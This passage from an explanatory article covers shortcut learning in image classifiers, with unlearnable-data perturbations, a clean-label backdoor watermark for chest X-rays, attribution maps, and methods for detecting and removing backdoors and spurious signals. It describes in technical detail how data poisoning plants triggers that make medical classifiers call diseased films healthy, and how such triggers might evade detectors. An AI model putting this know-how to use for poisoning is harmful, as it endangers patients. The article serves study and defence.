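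Yu and colleagues tested whether linear separability alone is enough. They generated random patterns that cluster by category, enlarged them into blocks of pixels, and added them faintly to the training images without using any network. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 13.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.7% to 11.0% on 100 ImageNet categories. Generating the patterns took under three seconds, while computing Huang and colleagues' perturbations for ImageNet took almost eight hours. Without the blocks, ordinary random cropping and flipping during training made the patterns ineffective.

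However, perturbations can prevent learning without being linearly separable. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) gives autoregressive perturbations as an example.

One method that Yu and colleagues tested adds adversarial examples to the training set with their original labels. It reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests a reason. If a perturbation adds faint cat patterns to pictures of dogs that are still labeled "dog", a network can learn that cat patterns mean "dog" and then misclassify ordinary cats. Huang and colleagues had found that their version of this method failed to prevent learning, so the details of the perturbation evidently matter.

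The added pattern can also be visible. Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, gave each category its own mark, in one of three forms:

- **Pixel patterns** set a few fixed pixel values to full brightness, on average 22 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture.
- **Watermarks** show the category's number in half-transparent handwritten digits, with different handwriting in each picture.
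- **Brightness patterns** slightly lighten or darken overlapping squares, in the same places for every picture in a category.

Each type of mark reduced the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 from above 70% to 40% or less. On ImageNet, the pixel patterns and the watermarks kept the best accuracy below 30%, compared with more than 50% for unaltered pictures, although the network classified up to 90% of the marked training pictures correctly. The handwritten numbers resemble the Chinese text on ImageNet's cartons, except that every picture has a mark and every category has its own. The 70% baseline is low for CIFAR-10, where well-trained networks reach about 95%, so better training might have changed the size of the effect.

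### Which defences undo the protection

A developer who suspects that images contain such patterns can weaken them in several ways. The table shows accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after training on perturbed ones.

| Defence | Perturbations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Huang and colleagues' | 19.9% |
| Best of four kinds of random alteration during training | Huang and colleagues' | 58.5% |
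| Adversarial training | Huang and colleagues' | 79% |
| Simple compression | Average over 12 methods | 81.7% |

Adversarial training alters each training image to raise the network's loss, then trains the network on the altered image. This discourages the network from relying on any pattern that a small change can reverse. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) describes how the owner can counter this by computing perturbations that keep the loss low even after the developer alters the images.

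*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) showed that compressing images weakens the protection these perturbations give. Compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, which is where the perturbations are. The paper also tested perturbations designed to withstand compression, and these still gave inadequate protection.

*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) describes a different defence, which directly uses the linear separability of the perturbations. The developer fits a linear model to the perturbed pictures, which mostly learns the added patterns, and then subtracts from every picture the components the model uses. This works best when all pictures in a category share one pattern, and less well against autoregressive perturbations.

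*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) constructs unlearnable data using only linear classifiers, while *When Priors Backfire* (2026) examines how pretraining makes the protection vulnerable. The developer has a lasting advantage, because the owner must choose a perturbation before publishing the photographs and cannot change copies that others have already downloaded, whereas the developer can wait for a better defence. Unlearnable examples may therefore deter a careless collector of photographs but are weak protection against a determined one.

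### Marks that prove who owns a collection

Some owners want others to use their images, but only with permission. In *X-Mark*, Kulkarni, Guo and Huang (2026) propose a way to show that someone trained a model on a protected collection of chest X-rays. They tested it on CheXpert, whose labels include "No Finding" for films without disease.

A neural network adds a different faint pattern to each selected chest X-ray, mostly within the chest area, changing pixel values by up to 16/255. The owner marks only X-rays labelled "No Finding", so every label stays correct. The pattern makes a healthy X-ray look diseased to an ordinary classifier, so a new model has to learn the pattern itself to get the label right during training. It also makes a diseased X-ray look healthy, and the owner later uses this effect as the test.

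To check a suspicious model, the owner submits 100 films that show disease, each with and without the pattern. If the pattern raises the predicted probability of "No Finding" by significantly more than 0.25 on average, the owner concludes that the model learned from the marked collection.

| Model tested | Pattern on the test films | Average rise in probability | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on marked films | X-Mark | 0.84 | below 0.001 |
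| Trained on unmarked films | X-Mark | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Trained on marked films | A different pattern | About 0 | 1.0 |

This technically fits the definition of data poisoning. It creates a clean-label backdoor whose trigger makes the model classify diseased films as healthy. Owners may be entitled to alter their own images, but the harm isn't limited to people who break the licence. The owner releases the same marked films for legitimate use, so a hospital that trains with permission gets the backdoor too. Kulkarni and colleagues themselves mention an alternative, "non-poisoning watermarks", which leave traces in a model without causing wrong answers.

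On unmarked films, the model trained on marked data had a diagnostic accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 81.9% for one trained on the original data. Models trained with six other marking methods scored between 80.7% and 84.3%, so the difference is more likely to be chance variation than a benefit of marking. When diseased films contained the pattern, the model labeled all of them "No Finding". An ordinary patient's film would not contain the pattern, so the main danger is that someone could obtain the program that generates it.

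Adding the pattern to a film could mislead even models that were never trained on marked films, since it raised the probability of "No Finding" by 0.26 in such a model. The pattern works partly as an adversarial example, as expected, since the researchers designed it to mislead an ordinary classifier. This weakens it as proof of ownership. If the test had required a rise of 0.1 instead of 0.25, the same figures would have wrongly identified that model as trained on marked films.

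A legitimate user would find the backdoor hard to remove. Retraining the final layer on clean films for 100 passes had little effect, as did pruning, which deletes parts of the network that clean images seldom activate. The pattern also survived when the researchers shrank the films to 128 by 128 pixels. They measured visual quality with image-comparison software, and those measurements do not show that a radiologist would read a marked film correctly.

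### Resizing, compression and scanner noise

Ordinary equipment and software also leave faint patterns in images. Scanners add noise, file formats discard detail, and software shrinks pictures to the fixed size that most networks need. If one hospital compresses its files more heavily and supplies most of the films that show disease, traces of compression will predict disease.

The factory defect detector studied by Kauffmann and colleagues shows what can happen when such a step changes. They used photographs of bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood, and shrank them to 224 by 224 pixels. The detector's score for a new picture $x$ is roughly its squared distance from the most similar pictures $u_j$ of flawless products:

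$$\text{score}(x) \approx \min_j \lVert x - u_j \rVert^2$$

The classifier labels an image as defective if its score is above a threshold. The first resizing method kept single pixels and dropped their neighbours, which left fine detail jagged. The second smoothed the image before shrinking it, which gave a better picture. Switching to the second method raised the share of missed defects from 4% to 26%.

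Suppose, for example, that jagged detail adds 10 to the score of every picture, a scratch adds 4, and the threshold for a defect is 12. A flawless product scores 10 and a scratched one scores 14, so the detector finds the scratch. If smoothing halves the detail's contribution to 5, the scratched product scores 9 and passes inspection.

PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that uses features from a pretrained network, also got worse. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85, while the simple detector's fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Both detectors learned only from pictures of flawless products, so neither had learned a link between fine detail and a label. The experiment therefore shows that they depended on fine detail in general. A medical classifier could likewise get worse if a hospital updates its imaging software.

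Signals spread over a whole image also seem to affect a network differently from signals confined to a small area. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh trained networks on 2,914 chest X-rays from CheXpert to detect pneumothorax. They added one of three artificial signals to the training X-rays: random noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in varying places. The noise represented traces left by scanners, and the squares represented hospital tags and treatment devices.

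Boland and colleagues then attached small linear classifiers, called probes, to several layers of the network to see how early an answer becomes available. A probe is confident when its probabilities are far from 0.5. For this test, the signal matched the diagnosis perfectly in training. When the signal was noise, probes in the earliest layers were far more confident than those in a network trained on clean films. When it was a square, most of the excess confidence appeared only in later layers. They suggest that early layers can detect noise directly, while a square takes more processing to recognise.

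They also measured how much the signals affected diagnosis, as the gap in sensitivity between aligned and misaligned cases:

| Share of training films in which the signal matched the diagnosis | Noise | Square, fixed place | Square, varying place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94 points | 91 points | 79 points |
| 75% | 45 points | 39 points | 20 points |

A network trained on clean films had a gap of 13 points when tested on films with added noise, so noise disturbs the diagnosis even when the network has not learned to rely on it. The noise was also fairly strong, at up to 15% of the brightness range, compared with about 3% for a limit of 8/255.

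Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern across early and late layers in MedCLIP, using real drains and scanners. On the NIH films, the probes' confidence began to differ between groups at the 13th of 16 layer blocks, which fits the idea that a drain is a localised signal. But confidence rose there for pneumothorax films both with and without drains, so the probes may have begun to recognise the disease instead. On the Spanish films, confidence in pneumothorax predictions jumped at the third block, as expected if the network detected scanner noise. They call this evidence inconclusive because films from one of the two scanners also have a visible "R" in the corner, which could act as a localised signal.

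## Finding out which signals a classifier uses

An attribution map that highlights the hospital's marker in the corner of a chest X-ray is not enough to show that the classifier relies on the marker, though many reports of shortcuts begin with that inference. The highlighted pixels may hardly affect the classifier's answer, or they may affect it even though the classifier never learned to link them with a label.

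Many developers never check which signals their classifiers use. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the available methods in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* and concluded that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcuts nor test for them.

### How attribution maps are computed

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, give formulas for three common methods. Applied to pixels, they work as follows:

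- Occlusion hides one part of the image and records how much the classifier's score falls.
- Integrated gradients starts from a blank image, turns it gradually into the real one, and adds up how much each pixel changes the score along the way.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the final score and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share of the score among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, until every pixel has a share.

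Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP for the horse pictures. The simplest possible classifier multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. If a blank image means one in which every pixel value is zero, all three methods then give pixel $i$ the same importance:

$$R_i = w_i x_i$$

A pixel can therefore get a high importance because its weight is large or because it is bright. Suppose a pale watermark pixel has a value of 0.9, the dark fur beside it has a value of 0.3, and both have a weight of 0.1. The watermark pixel gets an importance of 0.09 and the fur 0.03, although the classifier weights them equally. The calculation is more complicated in a deep network, and the methods produce different maps, but several methods still depend on pixel values in this way.

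### Sorting thousands of maps

A person can inspect a few dozen maps but not a million. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups similar maps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in one category.
2. Compare the maps in pairs and link each one to those most like it.
3. Use the links to give each image a few coordinates, so that images with closely linked maps end up near one another.
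4. Look for groups that lie apart from the rest, and inspect some of their pictures.

A separate group of maps suggests that the classifier processes the corresponding images differently. Using SpRAy, the researchers found the blue borders on aeroplane pictures, which they had missed when looking through the maps by hand.

ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so even checking the groups takes too long. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) added a score that ranks categories by how cleanly their maps separate into groups. "Laptop" scored very high because many of its pictures showed the same computer from the same angle on a white background. Another group consisted of watermarked pictures of garbage trucks. In a group of pictures of mannequins wearing stoles, the maps highlighted the mannequins' heads.

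Anders and colleagues also tested SpRAy on handwritten digits with a signal they had planted. They made ten training sets, coloured 20% of the pictures of a different digit in each, and trained a network on every set. The score was high for six of the ten digits. It was low for 2 and 4, but those networks had learned little or nothing from the colour. SpRAy missed the signal in the network for 8, which often mistook other coloured digits for an 8 but had a score close to zero.

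A high score does not prove that there is a shortcut either. In the category "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups contained ordinary pictures of trunks. Only the third looked suspicious, because all its pictures showed men's upper bodies. SpRAy lists candidate shortcuts, but someone still has to judge them and test whether the classifier depends on them.

### The cat-and-dog experiment

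In February 2026, Clark and colleagues directly tested whether a classifier relies on what a map highlights. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a clue to the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each and carried no information about the label. The third had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the average AUROC.

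| Watermarks in training | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, since their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the class. If attribution maps show what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out mainly in the maps of these networks.

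To check this, Clark and colleagues divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. They used five attribution methods, including LRP with the settings from the horse study. The ratio was around 2 for watermarked pictures, whichever version of the training data the network had used, and around 1 for the same pictures without the watermark. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue or only noise in training explained 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest in networks trained without watermarks.

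An edge-detection filter, which involves no classifier, highlighted the watermark in much the same way. Brightness also affected the importance scores. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the colour coding reversed, so that dark pixels had high values, the networks classified the pictures as well as before, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark's area less importance when the mark was present than when it was absent. The formula $w_i x_i$ suggests a reason, since reversing the coding in the example above changes the watermark pixel's value to 0.1 and the fur's to 0.7.

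This shows that a map highlighting a watermark is not enough to conclude that the classifier learned to use it as a clue. It does not overturn the finding about the horse classifier, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also cut the source tag out of horse pictures and pasted it onto a picture of a car. The tag's visibility alone also cannot explain their maps, because the maps highlighted it for only one of their two classifiers.

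The maps in the cat-and-dog experiment may also have been partly right that the watermarks influenced the networks. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on unmarked pictures and 0.87 when half the pictures had a mark, so the marks interfered with classification. A map can reflect this interference even if the network has learned no link between the mark and a label. The difference between interference and a learned shortcut matters to developers because removing watermarks from the training data would fix the shortcut but could not help a network trained without them.

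The study was limited to one standard type of network and the default settings of each attribution method. The researchers also took absolute values, which discards whether a pixel counted towards "dog" or "cat". Maps that keep this information might separate the networks better. Training had a small but statistically clear effect on the maps, which Clark and colleagues accept cannot be dismissed completely.

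Schnake and colleagues, two of whom worked on the horse study, still held the older view in October 2026, when they wrote that detecting shortcuts through attribution is "well established". Their experiment with watermarked digits does not test that claim, because they gave the program the watermark's location.

### Changing the image

A more direct test is to add or remove the signal and see whether the answer changes. Researchers did this when they exchanged the left-right markers on COVID-19 films and laid Chinese text over ImageNet pictures. The effect of the signal on one image is

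$$f(x_{\text{with}}) - f(x_{\text{without}})$$

where $f$ is the classifier's score for a category. This measures influence without any attribution map, but the edit can also disturb the classifier in ways unrelated to a shortcut, as the watermark did in networks that had never trained on one. Altering an unrelated patch of the same size is a useful control. A better one, if the developer can afford it, is to make the same edit for a second network trained without the signal.

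Editing an image can also fail to reveal a shortcut. A classifier that recognises the hospital from many clues, as in the pneumonia study, might give the same answer after someone removes the metal token. Some signals, such as a patient's age, are hard to edit.

If nobody has a particular signal in mind, a tester can hide the part of the image that shows the disease. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. They hid either the lungs or everything else, and cut along the exact outline of the lungs or along a rectangle around them. These are the results for effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, from networks trained on whole films:

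| Visible part of the test films | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everything except the lungs, cut along the outline | 0.86 |
| Only the lungs, cut along the outline | 0.47 |
| Only the rectangle around the lungs | 0.91 |

The networks did much better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. A radiology resident with five years' experience found only 2 of 35 cases of disease on films with the lungs hidden, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

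For effusion, the high score for the rectangle suggests that the networks used something just outside the lungs' outline. Some of that could be the fluid itself, which is a legitimate sign of effusion, and the outline also reveals the shape of the lungs. But networks trained and tested on films with the whole rectangle hidden still scored 0.74 for pneumonia. This is strong evidence of clues elsewhere in the film, although it doesn't show that a network trained on whole films would use them.

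Masking cannot reveal a shortcut inside the region that shows the disease, where a chest drain often lies. Sourget and colleagues met a similar problem in photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. Networks trained and tested without the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, were close to guessing (0.58 and 0.44), while networks that saw only the disc reached 0.78. The disc-only networks used the right part of the picture, but they were apparently responding to the size of the disc. Their score rose to 1.0 when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma pictures alone. Disc size is not by itself a sign of glaucoma; doctors compare the disc with the cup, a hollow at its centre.

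### Comparing patients and hospitals

Researchers can score aligned and misaligned cases separately, as in the chest drain studies, without editing images or having access to the network's internals, but somebody has to record whether each test image contains the signal. Misaligned cases may be scarce, which makes their score uncertain. The two groups can also differ in other ways, such as the size of the pneumothorax. As the MedCLIP results showed, the gap between the two scores depends heavily on which healthy patients the researchers include in each comparison.

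Researchers can test a classifier on another hospital's images without first naming the signal it uses. Sourget and colleagues tested their PadChest networks on 22,004 films from the NIH. Networks trained on whole films scored 0.72 for effusion, well below their results on the Spanish films. Networks trained with the lungs hidden scored 0.58 or 0.63 for effusion and between 0.51 and 0.55 for the other four conditions. The clues outside the lungs were therefore probably peculiar to the Spanish collection. However, the NIH films included the lungs, and the networks trained without them may have scored lower partly for that reason.

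If a classifier scores lower at a new hospital, something has changed, but it could be the patients, the equipment or the labelling rules. A classifier that scores well there may still rely on a shortcut that works at both hospitals, such as the presence of drains.

### Searching for signals nobody suspected

Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, developed a search for models that take pictures and text and answer in text. A user might show such a model a skin lesion and ask whether it is benign or malignant. The search has four steps:

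1. A separate model similar to CLIP scores how well each of about 20,000 English words, plus a list of medical terms, fits each test picture.
2. For each word, a linear model finds the direction in the multimodal model's internal activations that best predicts those scores.
3. The program calculates how much a small step in that direction would change the probability of the answer "malignant".
4. It repeats the calculation on resampled sets of pictures and keeps the words with a statistically reliable effect.

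A correlational method only checks whether the word's scores and the model's answers rise together. If a hospital's marker appears mostly on films with pneumonia, a model that uses only the lungs will still answer "pneumonia" more often for marked films, so a correlational method would wrongly indicate that the model uses the marker.

To compare the two approaches, Janizek and colleagues fine-tuned multimodal models on drawings with two features, such as colour and shape. One feature was positively correlated with the label, while the other was negatively correlated with it in training but positively correlated in the pictures used for the search. In 60 trials, visual concept ranking correctly identified the direction of the second feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for the correlational method. The low figure was expected because the researchers had arranged the pictures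 so that the correlation pointed the wrong way. Both methods worked well when the training and search pictures followed the same pattern.

The direction of an effect is also easier to get right than its size. Across all eight pairs of features in an earlier test, the correlation between the method's scores and the measured effects was 0.53. The method failed for features defined by position, such as left or right. Attribution maps are better suited to these.

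For one model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, the words "tattoo" and "purpura" (a purple rash) ranked high on photographs of skin. The pictures that best fitted these words showed blue or purple ink from doctors' pen marks, not tattoos or purpura. The researchers then added ink dots to computer-generated pictures of skin. The dots raised the predicted probability of cancer for dark skin whether or not the prompt included example cases, but for light skin only when it had none. Testing the model with only one kind of prompt could therefore miss a shortcut that appears with another.

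A related model gave lower probabilities of cancer to lesions shown on a face, neck or scalp than to lesions on plain skin. This would be hard to see in an attribution map, because the background fills most of the picture. The new method requires access to a model's internal calculations, so outsiders cannot use it on commercial models that they can reach only over the internet.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) searches individual pictures instead. The vision transformers in this study divide each picture into 196 patches and can still process it if some are missing. The researchers remove one patch at a time and record how much the probability of the correct category falls. Removing patches avoids a weakness of ordinary occlusion, in which the classifier may react to the grey square that covers a region. The researchers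 then divide the largest effect outside a box drawn around the object by the largest effect inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box.

Kang and colleagues applied this to ImageNet's validation pictures, leaving out those in which the box covered almost everything. They compared three transformers with the same design but different training:

| Training method | Average ratio, pictures all three models classified correctly | Average ratio, pictures at least one model got wrong |
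|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| DINO (without labels) | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| MAE (without labels) | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Some of the pictures with high ratios had watermarks that strongly influenced the prediction. But among correctly classified pictures, the three categories with the highest ratios were "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball". A space bar is one key on a keyboard, and nearly identical pictures also appear under "typewriter keyboard". A ball may occupy a single patch. When the box is small, far more patches lie outside it than inside, so the largest effect is more likely to fall outside by chance. In pictures of rapeseed, some boxes cover a whole field and others only a few plants. The ratio measures reliance on whatever lies outside the box, and a person has to decide whether that is spurious.

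Removing one patch at a time can also miss a signal that covers several patches. If a watermark spans ten patches, the model may still recognise it from the remaining nine.

### Backdoors without a known trigger

A tester who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger, so adding or removing it is impossible. Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Madry published in 2018, looks for the altered training images instead:

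1. Run all the training images with one label through the trained network and record each image's features $a_i$ from one of its later layers.
2. Subtract the average features $\bar{a}$ of that label.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the remaining values vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average in that direction, and treat the highest scores as suspicious:

$$s_i = \big((a_i - \bar{a}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

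This method works if the altered images stand out from the others with their label. Anders and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a small grey patch. When they put the patch on 10% of all pictures and relabelled those as aeroplanes, the method detected them with an AUROC of 1.0. When they instead put it on a quarter of the genuine aeroplanes, to imitate an accidental signal, the AUROC was about 0.5. A frog relabelled as an aeroplane differs more from the other aeroplanes than a real aeroplane with a patch does. By the same reasoning, clean-label poisoning should be harder to find than a backdoor with wrong labels.

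Activation clustering groups images by the same features. Tamang's version compresses each image's features to ten numbers, then splits the images with one label into two groups of similar images. It flags the smaller group if that group contains at most 35% of the images with that label. The limit is necessary because the method always produces two groups, even in clean data.

Tamang's September 2026 study applied both methods to the backdoors in small chest X-rays and CIFAR-10 pictures. How well the methods work depends on the fraction of images with the attacker's label that were altered. If that label originally covered a share $q$ of the training set and the poisoning rate is $p$, this fraction is $p/(q+p)$.

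| Images | Poisoning rate | Altered share under the attacker's label | Spectral signatures, AUROC | Altered images caught by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% |

The 35% limit probably explains why clustering failed in the last row. If altered pictures make up half of those labelled "aeroplane", they are no longer a small minority, so the program flags nothing. Tamang did not check whether the two groups matched the altered and clean pictures.

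Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures failed, but the formula suggests a reason. If the altered and clean images form two groups a distance $D$ apart, and the altered ones are a share $\varepsilon$ of the total, the average lies $\varepsilon D$ from the clean group and $(1-\varepsilon)D$ from the altered one. When 28% of the images are altered, these distances are $0.28D$ and $0.72D$, so the altered images stand out. At 50%, the distances are equal and the score cannot separate the groups. Other details must matter too, because Anders and colleagues got their perfect result on the same photographs at the same poisoning rate, though with a different and less accurate network.

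The scoring causes most of the decline on X-rays. Tamang converts each score into a rank within its label, so some clean films with the other label also get top ranks. Even if every altered film ranked above every clean one with the same label, the AUROCs would be only about 0.99, 0.94 and 0.90, close to the measured figures.

Tamang also averaged the two methods' results. Averaging worked better than spectral signatures alone on the X-rays, but the study does not show that it worked better than clustering. In one run at 5% poisoning, clustering detected every altered film with no false alarms, while flagging only the films that both methods marked as suspicious detected 62% of the altered ones. On unpoisoned data, clustering produced no false alarms for the X-rays, but it flagged about 3% of the pictures in two of five runs on CIFAR-10.

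The trigger in all these runs was a plain bright square. An attacker who knew about these defences could design a trigger to evade them. Both methods also need the training images and the network's internal features, so a hospital that buys a finished classifier usually cannot use either.

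## Repairing the data and the classifier

A developer can address a spurious signal by changing the training images, the training procedure or the finished classifier. The options depend on how much the developer knows about the signal. To remove a hospital's marker from X-rays, they need to know what it looks like. Other methods need only a record of which images contain the signal, and some are designed to work even when nobody has identified it.

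### Changing the training images

The simplest remedy for a marker at the edge of an X-ray is to crop it out. If the marker lies further in, inpainting software can replace it with plausible detail. The developer should treat every category alike, because if they inpaint only the marked films, and most of those show disease, traces of inpainting will predict disease just as the marker did. Cropping and inpainting do little against differences between hospitals that extend over the whole film. A chest drain is also hard to remove, because it often crosses the lung and inpainting it would mean making up the anatomy underneath.

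Balancing changes how often each kind of image appears in training. Suppose a collection has 1,000 diseased and 1,000 healthy films, with a mark on 950 of the diseased films and 50 of the healthy ones. The developer could keep only 50 films for each combination of label and mark, which balances the collection but discards 90% of it. Alternatively, they could show the network each diseased film without the mark and each healthy film with it 19 times as often as the other films. Both methods make the mark equally common with both labels, so by Bayes' rule, seeing it no longer changes the probability of disease. Repetition adds no new patients, however, and a large network may memorise the 100 repeated films.

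Müller and Berens tested repetition on chest X-rays from CheXpert. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion on films in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.46 on test films with the link reversed, and repeating the 5% of training films that broke the pattern raised it to 0.84.

A developer who can reproduce the mark can add it at random to images of every category. Li and colleagues did this with the watermark on ImageNet's cartons, retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50. Watermarking the test images then lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points instead of 25.4. The accuracy gain on cartons fell from 30 points to 14. Accuracy on unmarked images stayed at about 76%.

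Marking pictures at random weakens the original link between marks and cartons but doesn't remove it. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) report in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* that about 44% of carton training pictures have a watermark or web address. Suppose no other pictures have a mark, and a developer adds one to a random half of the collection. Then 72% of the cartons and 50% of the other pictures are marked, and a mark still multiplies the odds that a picture shows a carton by 1.4. To break the link completely, the developer would have to add marks to the other categories at a higher rate than to the cartons, or include a marked and an unmarked copy of every picture.

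### Training with group labels

If the images themselves have to stay as they are, a developer can still use a record of which ones contain the signal. Combining the label with the presence or absence of the signal gives four groups, such as pneumothorax with a drain and pneumothorax without one. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so a small group has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the group where the classifier does worst:

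$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $g$ is a group and $n_g$ is the number of images in it. In practice, the training program keeps raising the weight of whichever groups have the highest loss.

Last-layer retraining is cheaper. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed it under the name deep feature reweighting. The developer trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes everything except the final layer, and fits a new final layer to a small set $B$ that contains equal numbers from each group:

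$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \ell\big(w \cdot h(x_i) + b,\; y_i\big)$$

The features $h(x_i)$ stay the same, and only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ change. This can work if the network has learned to recognise both the bird and the background but gives the background too much weight in its final answer.

Li and colleagues compared group DRO and last-layer retraining on UrbanCars, a set of pictures made by pasting a car and another object onto a background. The classifier must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background (an alley or a forest road, for example) matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the other object (a fire hydrant or a cow). Both cues mislead in only 0.25% of the pictures. An ordinary network classified 97.6% of pictures correctly when the test had the same mix as the training set, but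 only about 28% when both cues misled. With labels for both cues, group DRO raised accuracy on the misleading pictures to 75%, and last-layer retraining raised it to 45%. Accuracy on the original mix fell to 91.6% with group DRO and 89.7% with last-layer retraining.

Both methods have trouble when the smallest groups contain very few images. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, trained networks to recognise smiles in 1,000 celebrity photographs in which a copyright tag almost always matched the label. Average accuracy over the four groups was 51.3% for ordinary training, 56.3% for group DRO and 53.0% for last-layer retraining, all close to guessing. A handful of smiling people with the wrong tag cannot represent the variety of smiling faces, however much weight they get. In tissue slides, where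 the hospital was the misleading signal, the same methods raised the average from 55.3% to about 72%.

Disentanglement uses the group labels in another way. Müller and Berens had their network split its features into a part $z_1$ for the disease and a part $z_2$ for the spurious signal, and they penalised any statistical dependence between the two:

$$\min_{\theta}\ L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

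$L_{\text{classification}}$ is the loss for predicting the disease from $z_1$ and the signal from $z_2$, $D$ measures dependence, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Two of the measures they tried were distance correlation, which compares the distances between images in the two parts, and mutual information, which a second network has to estimate. They also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns features that a second classifier cannot use to recover the signal.

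Their February 2026 benchmark used the CheXpert films and a set of retinal scans. The task for the scans was to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and the signal was an artificial filter that imitated scanner noise. The table gives the AUROC.

| Training method | Effusion, sex unrelated to diagnosis | Effusion, link with sex reversed | Drusen, link with filter reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
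| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with distance correlation. Rebalancing alone did practically as well on the X-rays, where the difference of 0.01 was smaller than the variation between training runs. The combination had a clearer advantage on the retinal scans. It also removed more of the information about sex from the X-ray network's disease features. A simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from those features with 85% accuracy after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after the combination, where guessing gives 50%. Training with mutual information worked about as well but took 52 minutes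 on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for the combination.

### Recalibrating a drain classifier

In their September 2026 study, Kina and Petersen left the trained network unchanged and corrected its probabilities afterwards. Recalibrating their ordinary CheXpert classifier separately for patients with and without a drain changed its AUROC from 0.995 on aligned cases and 0.226 on misaligned ones to 0.73 on both.

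The correction uses their formula for removing a group's base rate from a prediction:

$$f_g(r) = \frac{\dfrac{\pi^*}{\pi_g}\, r}{\dfrac{\pi^*}{\pi_g}\, r + \dfrac{1-\pi^*}{1-\pi_g}\,(1-r)}$$

Here $r$ is the predicted probability, $\pi_g$ is the share of group $g$ that has the disease in the training data (75% with a drain, 25% without), and $\pi^*$ is a common share to which every group is adjusted.

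Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 60% to a patient who has a drain but no pneumothorax, and 40% to a patient who has a pneumothorax but no drain. The healthy patient ranks higher. With $\pi^* = 0.5$, the formula gives the patient with the drain

$$\frac{0.667 \times 0.6}{0.667 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.4} = 33\%$$

and the patient without one
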